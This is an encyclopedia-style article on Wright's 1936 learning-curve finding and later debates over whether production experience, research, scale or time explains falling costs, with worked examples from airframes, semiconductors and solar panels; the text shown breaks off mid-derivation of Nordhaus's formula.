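# Wright's learning curves and the historical approach to technological change

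## Wright's 1936 finding and how a learning curve works

In production economics, a learning curve is the fall in labour or cost per unit as a plant or firm makes more of a product. The American aeronautical engineer Theodore Paul Wright described this in a February 1936 paper, *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes*. He found that each time the number of airplanes built doubled, the average labour per airplane fell by about 20%. Researchers have since fitted similar curves to ships, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors. The general hypothesis that unit cost is a power function of cumulative production (all the units made since the first) is now called Wright's law.

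Economists disagree about why costs fall along the learning curve. Some think people learn to make a product more cheaply by making it. Others attribute the fall to research, larger plants or the passage of time, and point out that lower costs also raise sales, so falling costs may be causing higher output rather than the reverse. This disagreement is part of a larger one about whether to explain technological change by the preferences, resources and techniques of the moment or by the history that led up to it. Wright had the narrower aim of estimating what an airplane would cost if a factory built more of them.

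### What Wright measured

Wright (1895–1970) studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made his career at the Curtiss aircraft company and its successor, Curtiss-Wright. He was Curtiss-Wright's director of engineering by the time of his *U.S. Methods of Aircraft Production* (1938), and he later ran the US Civil Aeronautics Administration. In an account quoted in Billon's *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting* (1960), Wright says he started in 1922 with a curve for labour only, drawn through two or three points from past production of the same model in different quantities. He used it for estimates and corrected it as more data came in. Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, thinks that the mass production of cars and the dream of a family airplane prompted the project.

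The 1936 graphs have cost, or one component of cost, on the vertical axis and N, the airplane's place in the production sequence, on the horizontal. On ordinary graph paper the line drops steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it looks straight. Wright had little data, even after years of collecting it. Mishina notes that N stayed below 150 in one case and below 40 in the other. He also suspects that Wright did not much care whether the horizontal axis showed cumulative output or output per month, a choice economists later treated as important. Factories built so few airplanes, so slowly, that a monthly rate was hardly usable.

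Wright listed quantity, design, tooling, engineering changes and size as influences on an airplane's cost. Size mattered because a large airplane does not need proportionately more parts, and workers can handle the parts more easily. But quantity interested him most, and he traced its effect on labour, material and overhead costs, all of which fell per airplane as the number built rose. According to dos Reis's *Manufacturing Progress Functions*, Wright attributed the fall in material cost to less waste, more efficient cutting and cheaper purchasing. He gave four reasons for the fall in labour cost: workers become more proficient, setup time for machines and fixtures spreads over more airplanes, larger quantities justify more labour-saving tooling, and a plant with enough tooling and standard procedure can use less skilled workers.

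Only the first of these explanations plainly describes learning. Thompson (2012) makes this point in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, though he counts three explanations and Billon counts four. The rest are compatible with learning by an organisation, but they fit ordinary economies of scale just as well, because a manufacturer that expects a long production run can equip its factory for one from the start. Mishina finds the same ideas in Adam Smith, who in 1776 attributed the productivity of a pin factory to dexterity, time saved in passing between tasks, and machines. Wright's account of the regularity he found therefore did not separate experience from scale.

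Wright deliberately avoided calling it a learning curve. Psychologists already used that phrase for individuals. William Bryan's 1890s studies of people learning telegraph code showed fast early gains, then slower ones, with a plateau along the way. Wright may not have been the first to find the relation. Thompson dates the use of a similar idea in military procurement and scheduling to at least a decade before 1936. Billon found two writers who credited Leslie McDill, the commander of McCook Field, an Army airfield near Dayton, Ohio. One dated McDill's work to 1925 and the other to about 1932, and neither gave a source. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) repeats the 1925 date. McDill never published his findings, so Billon concluded only that Wright was the first to make the relation known.

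### The formula and its arithmetic

In its usual modern form the curve is

C(n) = C(1) × n^(-b)

where C(n) is the cost of unit n, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b is the learning exponent. A larger b means a faster fall. If n doubles, cost changes by the factor (2n)^(-b) / n^(-b), which is 2^(-b) whatever the value of n. That factor is the progress ratio, the share of cost left after a doubling of cumulative production. The learning rate is one minus the progress ratio.

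Wright's labour data gave b = 0.322. Since 2^(-0.322) is 0.80, the progress ratio is 80% and the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs 100, unit 2 costs 80, unit 4 costs 64 and unit 8 costs 51.2. The formula also gives the costs of units between doublings, such as 70.2 for unit 3. Unit 10 costs 47.7, and unit 100 costs 22.7.

Each doubling of cumulative output takes as many units as all the production before it. The second unit completes the first doubling, but going from 1,000 units to 2,000 takes another thousand. In a plant with constant monthly output, costs therefore fall more and more slowly over time, even though the percentage drop per doubling stays the same. The formula also sets no minimum cost, so the predicted cost approaches zero as production grows, which is one reason critics have objected to it.

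Taking logarithms gives log C(n) = log C(1) − b × log n, the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Aircraft industry engineers, however, use "slope" to mean the progress ratio, so a higher percentage means less improvement, and an "80% slope" is steeper than a "90% slope".

Progress ratios vary with the kind of work. Hirschmann associates 80% with airframe manufacture, where assembly makes up about three-quarters of direct labour. He puts the ratio at about 85% when labour is split evenly between assembly and machine work, and at about 90% when only a quarter is assembly. He attributes the difference to workers' learning, which speeds up assembly more than work paced by machines. This seems right for labour hours, but a plant can also lower its costs by changing the machines.

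These differences create a problem for the formula itself. Asher (1956), in *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry*, asked whether the curve is straight on logarithmic scales. According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, Asher's main argument is that a total can follow a straight line only if all of its components have the same slope. Suppose, for example, that half the cost of the first unit is labour on an 80% curve and half is material on a 95% curve. The first doubling takes the total from 100 to 87.5, a progress ratio of 87.5%. After ten doublings, labour is a small part of the total, and the next doubling leaves 92.7% of the cost. The line for the total flattens, even though each component still follows its own power law exactly.

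Colasuonno observes that Wright's total-cost curve changes slope at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so Wright seems to have noticed that the slope is not constant. He had data for so few airplanes that the last two changes were presumably projections. Wright also assumed that no major design change would interrupt production, a condition few military aircraft have met.

### Average cost or the cost of a single unit

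The curve has two versions, which apply the same formula to different quantities. Wright's describes the cumulative average, the mean labour per airplane over all the airplanes built so far. The other, by J. R. Crawford, describes the cost of the individual unit. Crawford worked at Lockheed and then, just after the Second World War, with the Stanford Research Institute and the Air Force's procurement arm.

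Take an 80% curve and a first unit that costs 100. In Crawford's version the second unit costs 80. In Wright's version the *average* of the first two is 80, so together they cost 160 and the second unit costs 60. The gap persists as production goes on:

| Units built (n) | Unit version: cost of unit n | Unit version: total cost so far | Average version: average so far | Average version: total cost so far | Average version: cost of unit n |
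|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 80 | 160 | 60 |
| 4 | 64 | 314.2 | 64 | 256 | 45.4 |
| 8 | 51.2 | 534.6 | 51.2 | 409.6 | 35.5 |

A buyer and a contractor could agree on "an 80% curve" and on the cost of the first airplane, and still be 31% apart on the price of eight. For long runs the difference approaches 47%. In the average version total cost is C(1) × n^(1−b), so one more unit adds roughly (1 − b) times the current average, or 68% of it when b is 0.322. (This compares the two versions with identical parameters. An estimator who fits each version to the same factory records will get a different C(1) and b for each, and the forecasts will usually end up much closer together.)

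The choice also affects how strong the evidence looks. Averages smooth out variation, so if the hundredth airplane takes twice the usual labour, the cumulative average rises by only about 1%. Successive averages also share nearly all their data. A tight fit to cumulative averages is therefore weaker support for the formula than an equally tight fit to single units. Billon, who defined the curve by cumulative averages, got a correlation index above 0.90 for 50 of the 54 products he studied, and some of that closeness probably comes from the averaging.

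In practice, even the unit version seldom uses data on single units, because manufacturers record labour by lot. Dos Reis points out that Crawford's own figures were averages for the lot produced in a month. An analyst must therefore decide which unit a lot's average represents, and early in a run it is not the middle one. On an 80% unit curve where the first unit costs 100, the first eight units average 66.8. The formula gives that cost at about n = 3.5, while the lot's midpoint is 4.5.

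A further variant from the Stanford Research Institute allows for experience that a plant brings from earlier products. It replaces n with n + B, where B is the number of units equivalent to that experience. With B at 10, the step from the first unit to the second lowers cost by under 3% instead of 20%, because the plant is in effect going from its eleventh unit to its twelfth. The idea is sensible, but Colasuonno reports conflicting accounts of its use. Many authors called this version widely used. However, one wrote that the institute itself had dropped it because the right B was hard to find for current programmes, and another wrote that it was little used because a plain straight line fitted most data just as well.

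### From airframe labour to defence budgets

Wright's curve spread quickly because the United States was about to build military aircraft in enormous numbers. Labour, floor space and materials were short during the war, and the Army Air Forces made manufacturers report production data so that it could track them. Planners came to expect hours per airframe to fall steadily and scheduled production accordingly. Billon writes that hundreds of aircraft plants were using the technique by the end of the war. In 1960 he listed many uses besides forecasting labour. Manufacturers used the curve to price defence contracts and subcontracts, and to work out how much floor space and working capital a programme would need. The Air Force used it to judge how fast a plant could expand in an emergency and whether a contractor was performing well.

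As the curve came into wide use, some people suspected that it had become self-fulfilling, since a manager who hires and schedules for an 80% curve may get one for that reason alone. Billon tested this on three Midwestern manufacturers that did not plan with the curve, and in most cases labour hours still declined in a regular way. That is decent evidence against the suspicion, though three firms are a small sample. Billon also found that slopes varied widely, even between models of one product from one firm, so he thought the curve was of limited use for forecasting before production started. Once a few lots were complete, he could estimate the slope and project from there. The errors in these projections were under 7% for about seven in ten of the 54 products, but between 20% and 25% for four of them.

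In 1948, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, were comparing the costs of alternative weapon systems. They were about to relate cost to the rate of output alone when they learned from airframe production data that the number of units already built also mattered, as Alchian (1963) recalled in *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production*. He had finished the paper by 1949, but it drew on classified data and did not appear in a journal until 1963.

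Alchian studied 22 airframe factories. According to Colasuonno's summary, when Alchian predicted the labour for a plant's first thousand aircraft from an industry-wide curve, or from a curve for bombers, fighters or trainers, the weighted average error was 25%. Curves fitted to the manufacturer's own record did little better, at 22%. Within the range of his data, he also found no sign that labour per aircraft stopped falling, but the analyst P. Guibert and a study at Boeing both concluded that the curve levels off after a large number of units.

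RAND produced other studies of airframe production around the time of Alchian's. *An Airframe Production Function* examined the reliability of what it called the "Minus One-third" or "Eighty Per Cent" curve. The two names describe nearly the same curve, since an exponent of minus one-third gives a progress ratio of 79.4%. Arrow and Arrow (1950), in *Methodology Problems in Airframe Cost-Performance Studies*, looked for ways to predict how changing an airframe's specifications would affect its cost. One of the two was Kenneth Arrow, whose 1962 theory of learning by doing, the best known in economics, holds that producing or investing generates knowledge that lowers later costs.

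The terminology was never standardized. Billon found that by the late 1950s the Air Force used "learning curve", Douglas "time reduction curve", Boeing "improvement curve", Martin "experience curve" and McDonnell "progress curve". He disliked "learning curve" because it suggested that the workers made all the improvements, when much of the later gain had to come from management and engineering.

American defence analysts still use the method, mostly in Crawford's unit version. In *Should a Production Rate Variable Be Included in Military Aircraft Learning Curves?*, Ahern, Ritschel and colleagues added a term for lot size and tested it on 68 Air Force aircraft programmes with 540 production lots in total. The term represents economies of scale, which make a large lot cheaper but do not lower the cost of the next one. Adding it cut the median percentage error by an average of 10% relative to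 the ordinary curve (95% confidence interval 1% to 19%).

The direction of that result is plausible, but its size may be overstated. Ahern and colleagues tested each model on the same lots they had fitted it to, and the programmes averaged only about eight lots each. An extra parameter would tend to reduce the errors somewhat even if lot size had no effect. But Wright's original list of causes did mix learning with scale, and aircraft buyers are still trying to separate the two.

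### When price replaces labour hours

Outside defence, analysts rarely have a factory's labour records, but they often have an industry's prices and an estimate of its cumulative output. A plot of price against cumulative output is called an experience curve. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made it famous among managers in the 1960s. It has the same formula as Wright's learning curve and also forms a straight line on logarithmic paper, but it tracks an industry's prices rather than a factory's labour.

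Labour is only a part of cost, and a price also contains a profit margin. Suppose that a producer's cost falls from 80 to 64 over one doubling while competition drives its price from 100 to 70. The progress ratio is 80% on cost and 70% on price, and the ten-point difference comes from a smaller profit margin. When a dominant firm holds its price up, price falls more slowly than cost. Cost data can also mislead. BCG's *The Experience Curve* warns that a firm's choice to book spending as an expense or as capital can distort the apparent change in cost.

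The two measures can differ widely even for one product from one plant. According to Mishina's figures, direct labour per airframe on Boeing's B-17 bomber fell by 89% between September 1941 and August 1944, while the price to the government fell by only about 40% from the first mass-production model to the last. Materials made up most of an airplane's total cost. The later aircraft were also much improved, so the price of a bomber of fixed quality fell by more than 40%.

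An analyst who works with prices must also adjust for general inflation, which does not affect hours of labour, and decide how to handle changes in the product. Wright could compare successive airplanes of the same model, but an industry produces a changing mix of models, so its price series depends on how the statistician links old models to new ones.

The horizontal axis also changes. Cumulative production now adds up the output of many firms, which in effect assumes that each firm benefits from what its rivals have made. If early production went unrecorded, the total starts too low, so it doubles sooner than the true total and the learning rate looks smaller than it was. An industry's experience curve can still be useful, but a 20% learning rate for prices is a different finding from a 20% learning rate for one plant's labour.

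Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, not Gavin Wright, the economic historian whose argument about history and technology came sixty years later. Its usual rival is the general form of Moore's law, the hypothesis that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year, however much is produced. The name comes from Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the number of components on a chip. If production stopped for a year, cost would keep falling under Moore's law but stay the same under Wright's. When cumulative production grows at a constant percentage rate, however, both laws give the same path for cost. For example, if cumulative production doubles every two years, an 80% learning curve is equivalent to a 10.6% fall in cost each year.

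## The view that production itself lowers costs

If the general form of Moore's law is right, there is little to do but wait for technologies to get cheaper. Growth theory in the 1950s had a similar implication. Robert Solow and other economists showed that more machines alone could not explain the rise in output over two centuries, so technological progress had to be the missing factor. Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics* that they modeled this progress as a function of time. Kenneth Arrow did not consider this an explanation. In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971), he called trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to adjust. His theory of learning by doing tied progress to investment instead.

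The evidence Arrow started from was already familiar. Ferguson (1969), in *Learning by Doing*, called learning on the job a fact that hardly required explanation, yet no theory of production, distribution or growth had included it before Arrow's. The evidence included learning curves for airframes and machines, as well as the record of the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. Horndal had no new investment for 15 years, but its output per worker-hour rose by about 2% a year, or roughly 35% over the period. This is evidence against attributing all such gains to new equipment or bigger plants. It is not conclusive, because Arrow only presumed from the lack of investment that working methods had stayed the same.

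Measured gains from learning range from a few percentage points, in some tasks that individuals do alone, to tenfold increases in group activities such as assembling airframes (Jovanovic 1995). Jovanovic concedes that much of what looks like learning by doing is costly investment at the start of production, when a firm trains its workers, assigns extra engineers and gets new equipment running. He still concludes, from the large number of examples, that learning by doing matters a lot.

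### Arrow's model of growth

Drawing on the psychology of learning, Arrow argued that people learn by solving new problems and gain little from repeating old ones. Each new machine changes the conditions people work in and so gives them something new to learn. He therefore measured experience by cumulative gross investment, which counts every machine ever installed, including those since scrapped, rather than by cumulative output, as Wright's curve does.

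In the model, each machine has a number G, its place in the order of installation. All machines have the same capacity, but machine G needs labour proportional to G^(-b), which is Wright's formula with machines in place of airplanes. If the first machine needs 100 workers and b is one-third, machine 1,000 needs 10 workers and machine 8,000 needs 5.

Each machine embodies the knowledge of its date and never improves afterwards. Machine 1,000 still needs its 10 workers when machine 8,000 is running beside it with 5. As knowledge accumulates wages rise, until the older machine's output no longer covers its wage bill and its owner scraps it. (One odd result is that the model cannot reproduce the Horndal effect. A plant that installs no new machines would see no gain in productivity at all, apart from what it got by scrapping its worst ones.)

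The case for public support is that installing a machine reduces the labour needed for later machines, which other investors buy. Suppose someone installs one extra machine after number 8,000, and other investors then install 8,000 more as planned. Each later machine moves one place down the curve. The saving on each is minute, but the savings add up to the difference between the labour that machine 8,000 needs and the labour that machine 16,000 needs, which is 5 minus 3.97, or about one worker. The extra machine therefore saves other firms about a fifth as much labour as it uses. Its buyer gets none of that saving, so investors who consider only their own returns will invest too little.

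The assumption that nobody pays for the knowledge gained through production also allows competition to work in Arrow's model. Doubling both machines and workers more than doubles output, because the added machines are better than the earlier ones. If firms had to pay the full value of what each input adds, the payments would exceed the value of what they produce.

Arrow's model is therefore an equilibrium model, in which investors foresee future wages correctly and maximise profit, and the labour market clears. History matters only through G, the number of machines installed so far. Two economies with the same G have the same best technique available, however they reached it. The best-known model of learning by doing thus adds one variable to equilibrium economics, although learning by doing is sometimes presented as an alternative to it.

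In the model, output and G grow at the same rate, g, in the long run, while the labour needed per machine falls at b × g. The labour force must therefore grow at (1 − b) × g, so output per worker grows at b/(1 − b) times the growth rate of the labour force. If b is one-third and the labour force grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by only 0.5% a year, a quarter of the rate at Horndal.

Arguably, b should be larger for a whole economy than for one factory, since firms also learn from each other. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, roughly estimates b using a simplified version of the model. He starts from estimates for ships and airframes, which go up to about one-third, and allows spillovers between firms to double that. He regards anything above about two-thirds as fairly implausible. At two-thirds, output per worker would grow by a respectable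 2% a year in the same example. But growth could continue without a growing labour force only if b reached 1, as it does in Paul Romer's later growth model. Groth also notes that learning within a single production line tends to fade, and that new products then restart it.

Arrow's complaint about trends therefore applies in part to his own model. A subsidy to investment raises the level of output, but the long-run growth rate depends on b and the labour force, which the subsidy does not change. Solow (1997), in *Learning from ‘Learning by Doing’*, added random innovations as a second source of progress. In his version, learning lowers labour requirements smoothly as firms invest, while innovations cut them in jumps.

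### From labour hours to market share

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) came to a similar idea while working for a client in a process industry. The client had been cutting its costs for years but was still only a marginal competitor. In *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, Henderson, BCG's founder, describes how BCG guessed that the client and its larger competitors were on the same cost curve, with the competitors further along. A later study of television components found that the costs of colour and black-and-white parts fell at strikingly different rates, although the same workers made both in the same factory. A learning curve would explain this if the colour parts were newer, since their cumulative output would then double sooner.

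In 1966 BCG compared semiconductor prices with the industry's cumulative output. Some prices, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily by about 25% with each doubling of output. Others hardly moved for a long time and then fell steeply. BCG named the steady pattern the experience curve and extended it from direct labour to every cost of getting a product to its user, including research, advertising and overhead. It put the typical fall in total cost at 20% to 30% per doubling. Henderson put the fall in labour hours at 10% to 15%, so BCG was claiming that other costs fell faster than labour. He observed that firms moving down the curve substituted capital for labour on a large scale.

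If one firm has made twice as many units as its rival and both are on an 80% curve, the leader's unit cost is 80% of the rival's. The leader can undercut the rival and still make a profit, which wins it more sales and more experience. BCG wrote in a later review of the idea that market leadership could bring a self-perpetuating cost advantage.

But the leader had to pass its savings on. A firm that held its price steady while its costs fell would earn a growing margin, which would attract competitors. *The Experience Curve-Reviewed*, another BCG essay, points out that new entrants start with high costs but lower them quickly because they grow from a small base. Suppose a leader has made 8,000 units and an entrant 1,000, and each makes another 1,000 in the next year. On an 80% curve, the entrant's unit cost falls from 100 to 80, while the leader's falls only from 51 to 49. An entrant that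 survives the first few doublings closes much of the gap.

The semiconductor evidence compared an industry's prices with the industry's output, so it did not really test this strategy, which depends on each firm's costs falling with its own output. If every firm learned equally from what all of them made, the industry's curve would look the same, but a large market share would bring no cost advantage. BCG did have some data on individual firms. Antitrust litigation had made public confidential records from General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers, and BCG plotted them against each firm's own cumulative output. But records from three makers of electrical equipment are limited evidence for a rule about all businesses.

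Henderson was confident enough of the rule to write that anyone could observe it in any business and any element of cost, and that its absence was almost a warning of mismanagement. That makes the claim hard to refute, because a firm whose costs don't fall counts as badly run. He was more cautious about the cause, which he said nobody had adequately explained. He also noticed that costs did not fall as expected in firms that demanded a high return before they would invest, which fits Arrow's emphasis on investment better than the idea that volume alone lowers costs.

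In the later review, BCG softened its view, arguing that the classic curve is still useful in stable industries that compete on cost but is not enough where new products appear frequently. A lead in the old product does not help much when a rival gets a head start on the next one. BCG's examples include Facebook overtaking Myspace, which the experience curve does not explain.

### Why a learning firm may sell below cost

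Spence (1981), in *The Learning Curve and Competition*, worked out what a profit-maximising firm should do if its unit cost depends on its own accumulated volume. The main result follows from a simple observation. When a firm makes one extra unit today, every later unit moves one place down the curve. If it would otherwise have made 1,000 units in total, it will now make 1,001, and its total cost rises by the cost of the 1,001st unit. The true cost of a unit made today is therefore close to what a unit will cost at the end of the run, and may be far below what the firm is spending on it now. (This ignores interest. With interest, later savings are worth less and the true cost is somewhat higher.)

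In a two-year example, a firm with no rivals can sell 100 − P units each year at price P. A unit costs 80 to make in the first year, and each unit made that year lowers the unit cost in the second year by 1.2.

| | Year 1 price | Year 1 sales | Year 1 unit cost | Year 2 price | Year 2 sales | Year 2 unit cost | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ignores learning | 90 | 10 | 80 | 84 | 16 | 68 | 356 |
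| Firm plans for learning | 75 | 25 | 80 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 500 |

The firm that plans for learning charges 75 in both years, while its unit cost falls from 80 to 50. It loses 5 on each unit in the first year, 125 in total, and earns 625 in the second. In both years, one more sale adds 50 to revenue, the same as the second-year unit cost, after allowing for the lower price on all the other units.

The first-year loss is an investment that pays off even though there is no competitor to drive out, so a regulator who inferred predatory pricing from a price of 75 and a cost of 80 would be wrong. Learning always gives the firm a reason to charge less than it otherwise would, but the price falls below current cost only if learning is steep enough. If each unit lowered later costs by 0.5 instead of 1.2, the firm would charge about 86.7 in the first year, which is less than the 90 it would charge without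 learning but still more than its cost.

Spence used a two-period model to compare competing firms that commit to a production plan in advance with firms that respond to what their rivals have done so far. In the second case, a firm has another reason to produce a lot early, because a rival that sees the firm's lower costs will plan to produce less. He also examined cases where some of a firm's learning spills over to another firm, which weakens the incentive to take early losses.

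### Why the curve might be a power law

None of this explains why costs should follow a power law, since Arrow, BCG and Spence all took a curve of this general kind as given. One explanation, from Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), treats improvement as a search in which a firm tries techniques at random from a fixed set of possibilities and keeps any that turns out cheaper. Muth had a factory in mind. As *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) describes his argument, shop-floor staff learn through experience and look for new ways of doing things.

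If a process has a single component, whose cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a random new technique has a probability C of being cheaper than the current cost C. When it is cheaper, it halves the cost on average, so the expected improvement from one attempt is C × C/2. Improvements therefore become rarer and smaller as the cost falls. The average cost after m attempts is 1/(m + 1), which is a tenth of the starting cost after 9 attempts and a hundredth after 99. For large m, this is a power law with an exponent of 1.

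An exponent of 1 means a progress ratio of 50%, which is much faster improvement than most real technologies show. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011) gets slower improvement by linking components. One of the paper's examples of a component is the step "move a box across a room", which a factory might do with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. The conveyor might itself be cheaper but require changes to the steps on either side. In the model, changing one component means drawing new costs for all d components in its cluster, and the firm accepts the change only if the cluster's total cost goes down.

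When components are linked, success becomes much rarer as the cost falls. With two linked components, each possible pair of new costs is a point in a square. The pairs that beat the current total lie in a triangle in one corner, and if the current total halves, the triangle's area falls to a quarter. With three components, the corresponding volume falls to an eighth. With d linked components and a current total cost of C, the chance of success is proportional to C^d. The average size of a successful step is still proportional to C, so the expected improvement per attempt is proportional to C^(d+1). The cost after m attempts is therefore proportional to m^(-1/d).

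| Linked components (d) | Chance of success after cost halves, relative to before | Exponent (1/d) | Progress ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 70.7% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.333 | 79.4% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 84.1% |

With three linked components, the total number of attempts must grow about eightfold to halve the cost. This gives a progress ratio of 79.4%, very near Wright's 80%. The total number of components does not affect the exponent, so a product with thousands of parts could improve as fast as one with ten if its parts were equally independent.

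The match with Wright's figure is less impressive than it looks, because the value d = 3 did not come from counting the links in an airplane. The full formula for the exponent is 1/(γd), where γ represents how hard it is to find a better version of one component. A technology with d = 1 and γ = 3 would therefore have the same 79.4% progress ratio. McNerney and colleagues suggest calculating d from engineers' charts of which parts affect which others, then checking whether technologies with more interdependent designs improved more slowly. They acknowledge that γ is hard to measure independently, so the test would have to assume that differences in γ average out.

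In a real design some components have more links than others, and the component that is hardest to improve eventually dominates the cost. If one component is the only bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly when someone improves it. If several components are equally hard to improve, the total cost falls more smoothly. This could explain why some technologies have smooth experience curves and others have jagged ones. Muth's theory is also compatible with improvement that starts slowly, proceeds irregularly and eventually stops, which deals with the objection that a power law has no minimum cost.

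The search models give good reason to expect cost to fall as a power law in m, the number of attempts at improvement. They support the view that production lowers costs only if production generates those attempts. If a factory gets one chance to try something new with each unit it makes, m is cumulative production and the result is Wright's law. But the attempts could equally come from a research laboratory, in which case cost would depend on research effort rather than production. McNerney and colleagues say their model could apply to learning by doing, research or capital investment. The models also assume blind search, but an engineer who understands the process should do better.

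### Buying a technology early

Those who believe that production causes the fall draw a practical conclusion: a technology that is too expensive today may become cheap if enough people buy it. Solar panels are the usual example. Clancy, in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, cites a 20% fall in their cost with every doubling of the number installed. If installing panels caused that fall, then governments that subsidised early buyers helped to make solar power cheap for everyone who came later. (The same numbers would appear if cheaper panels caused the higher sales.)

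The cost of such a policy depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose a new technology costs 100 per unit once 1,000 units have been made, an established alternative stays at 50, and the learning rate is 20%. The new technology reaches 50 at about unit 8,600. Until then someone has to pay the difference, which totals about 107,000. Later savings repay this by about unit 22,000, ignoring interest. With a learning rate of 10%, the technology does not reach 50 until about unit 95,600, and the total is about 789,000. Halving the learning rate therefore makes the policy more than seven times as expensive, so a government needs a fairly good estimate of the rate before it commits itself, when there is little data to estimate it from.

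Private firms may make this investment themselves, as the firm in the two-year example did. In *The Learning Curve in a Competitive Industry*, Petrakis, Rasmusen and Roy (1997) analysed an industry with free entry in which firms take prices as given and later earn a return on what they have learned. They found that the market outcome in such an industry is always socially efficient. A steep learning curve is therefore not enough to justify a subsidy. A firm that can keep what it learns has good reason to accept early losses if it can finance them.

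The usual objection to the strategies of BCG and Spence is that firms cannot keep what they learn to themselves. Engineers change jobs, suppliers sell the same improved equipment to everybody, and competitors take products apart. In the two-year example, if rivals copy everything the firm learns, competition drives the second-year price down to cost. The firm will earn nothing in the second year, so in the first it ignores learning, charges 90 and sells 10 units. In the second year the unit cost is 68, and buyers take 32 units at that price. An eleventh unit in the first year would have lowered the cost of each of those 32 units by 1.2, but the total saving of about 38 would all have gone to the buyers, so the firm had no reason to make it.

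Advocates of public support accept that learning leaks and use this as an argument for their position. The more it leaks, the less a firm gains from early production and the more everyone else benefits, which is Arrow's argument about investment again. A firm that buys market share is betting that its knowledge will stay inside the firm, while a government that subsidises deployment is betting that it will spread, so both depend heavily on how much knowledge leaks in a given industry. Governments have used spillovers to justify supporting their semiconductor makers, and Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers*, measured them for memory chips. Leakage across borders is a further problem because a country that pays for the learning will share the benefit with countries that did not.

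Even where knowledge spreads to other firms, subsidising purchases is only one possible response. Shell (1966), in *Toward A Theory of Inventive Activity and Capital Accumulation*, agreed with Arrow that knowledge comes partly as a by-product of investment, and treated it as a public good that many firms can use at once. He argued that a society can also produce more knowledge by devoting resources directly to invention. In his model, a tax on output pays for research, so the government can lower production costs without buying extra machines.

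## The view that research, scale and time explain the curve

If real industries work like Shell's model, their costs may fall for reasons that have little to do with how much they produce, and the experience curve could be mostly a by-product of those other causes. Sceptics agree that costs fall and that the plot is often a straight line, but they doubt that production experience is the cause. Thompson calls the relation between unit cost and cumulative output one of the best-documented regularities in economics, but finds too little direct evidence that organisational learning causes it.

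### How a straight line can appear without learning

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that two steady trends are enough to produce Wright's law. Suppose cumulative production N grows at a constant rate g while cost C falls at a constant rate p:

N(t) = N(0) × exp(gt)

C(t) = C(0) × exp(−pt)

Cumulative production then reaches any given level N at time t = ln(N/N(0)) / g. Substituting this into the second equation gives

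C = C(0) × (N/N(0))^(−p/g)

which is a power law with exponent p/g. If cumulative production grows by 10% a year and cost falls by 3%, the exponent is 0.3 and the learning rate is 19%. The result holds whatever causes the two trends. The cost of solar panels would also form a straight line against the total number of airline tickets ever sold, provided that both changed at steady rates.

Real industries come close to these conditions. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) studied 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and found that cumulative production tends to follow a fairly smooth exponential trend. They also replicated an earlier finding that the exponent of the experience curve is usually very close to the ratio of the two rates, as Sahal's formula predicts. The trend is smooth partly because one bad year hardly changes a running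 total. If cumulative production normally grows by 10% a year and a slump halves one year's output, the total ends that year less than 5% below its trend.

It is hard to tell whether time or cumulative production explains costs better, even with both in the equation. The logarithm of cumulative production rises nearly in a straight line with time, so small changes in the data or the equation can shift the estimated effect from one to the other. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, give several examples. In Papineau's study of renewable energy in different countries, for instance, adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience.

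Causation can also run the other way, with lower prices raising sales. In an example from Clancy, the cost of solar panels falls by 20% every two years regardless of production, and demand doubles each time the price falls by 20%. Cumulative production goes from 0.4 megawatts in 1976 to 0.8 in 1978 and 1.6 in 1980. Plotting cost against cumulative production gives a perfect 80% curve, but a government that bought extra panels would not make them cheaper.

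The slope in this example measures how buyers respond to price. If each 20% price cut had raised demand by only 50%, the same technical progress would eventually have produced an apparent learning rate of about 32%. When buyers respond less to price, the industry appears to learn faster, because cumulative production grows less for the same fall in cost.

### Nordhaus's formula

In most industries, costs probably fall partly because of production and partly for other reasons. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, showed what goes wrong when an analyst fits an experience curve to such an industry. His model comes down to two equations:

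p = h + r × g

g = e × p + z

The first equation describes the yearly fall in cost, p, as the sum of progress unrelated to production, h, and learning, which equals the true learning exponent r times the growth rate of cumulative production, g. The second equation describes demand. The price falls in line with cost, and sales rise by e percent for each 1% cut in price, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Sales also grow by z a year for other reasons, such as rising population and incomes. When growth is steady, yearly and cumulative output grow at the same rate, so g can stand for both.

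Solving the two equations gives p = (h + r × z) / (1 − e × r) and g = (e × h + z) / (1 − e × r). The exponent that the analyst measures is p/g, so

measured exponent = (h + r × z) / (e × h + z)

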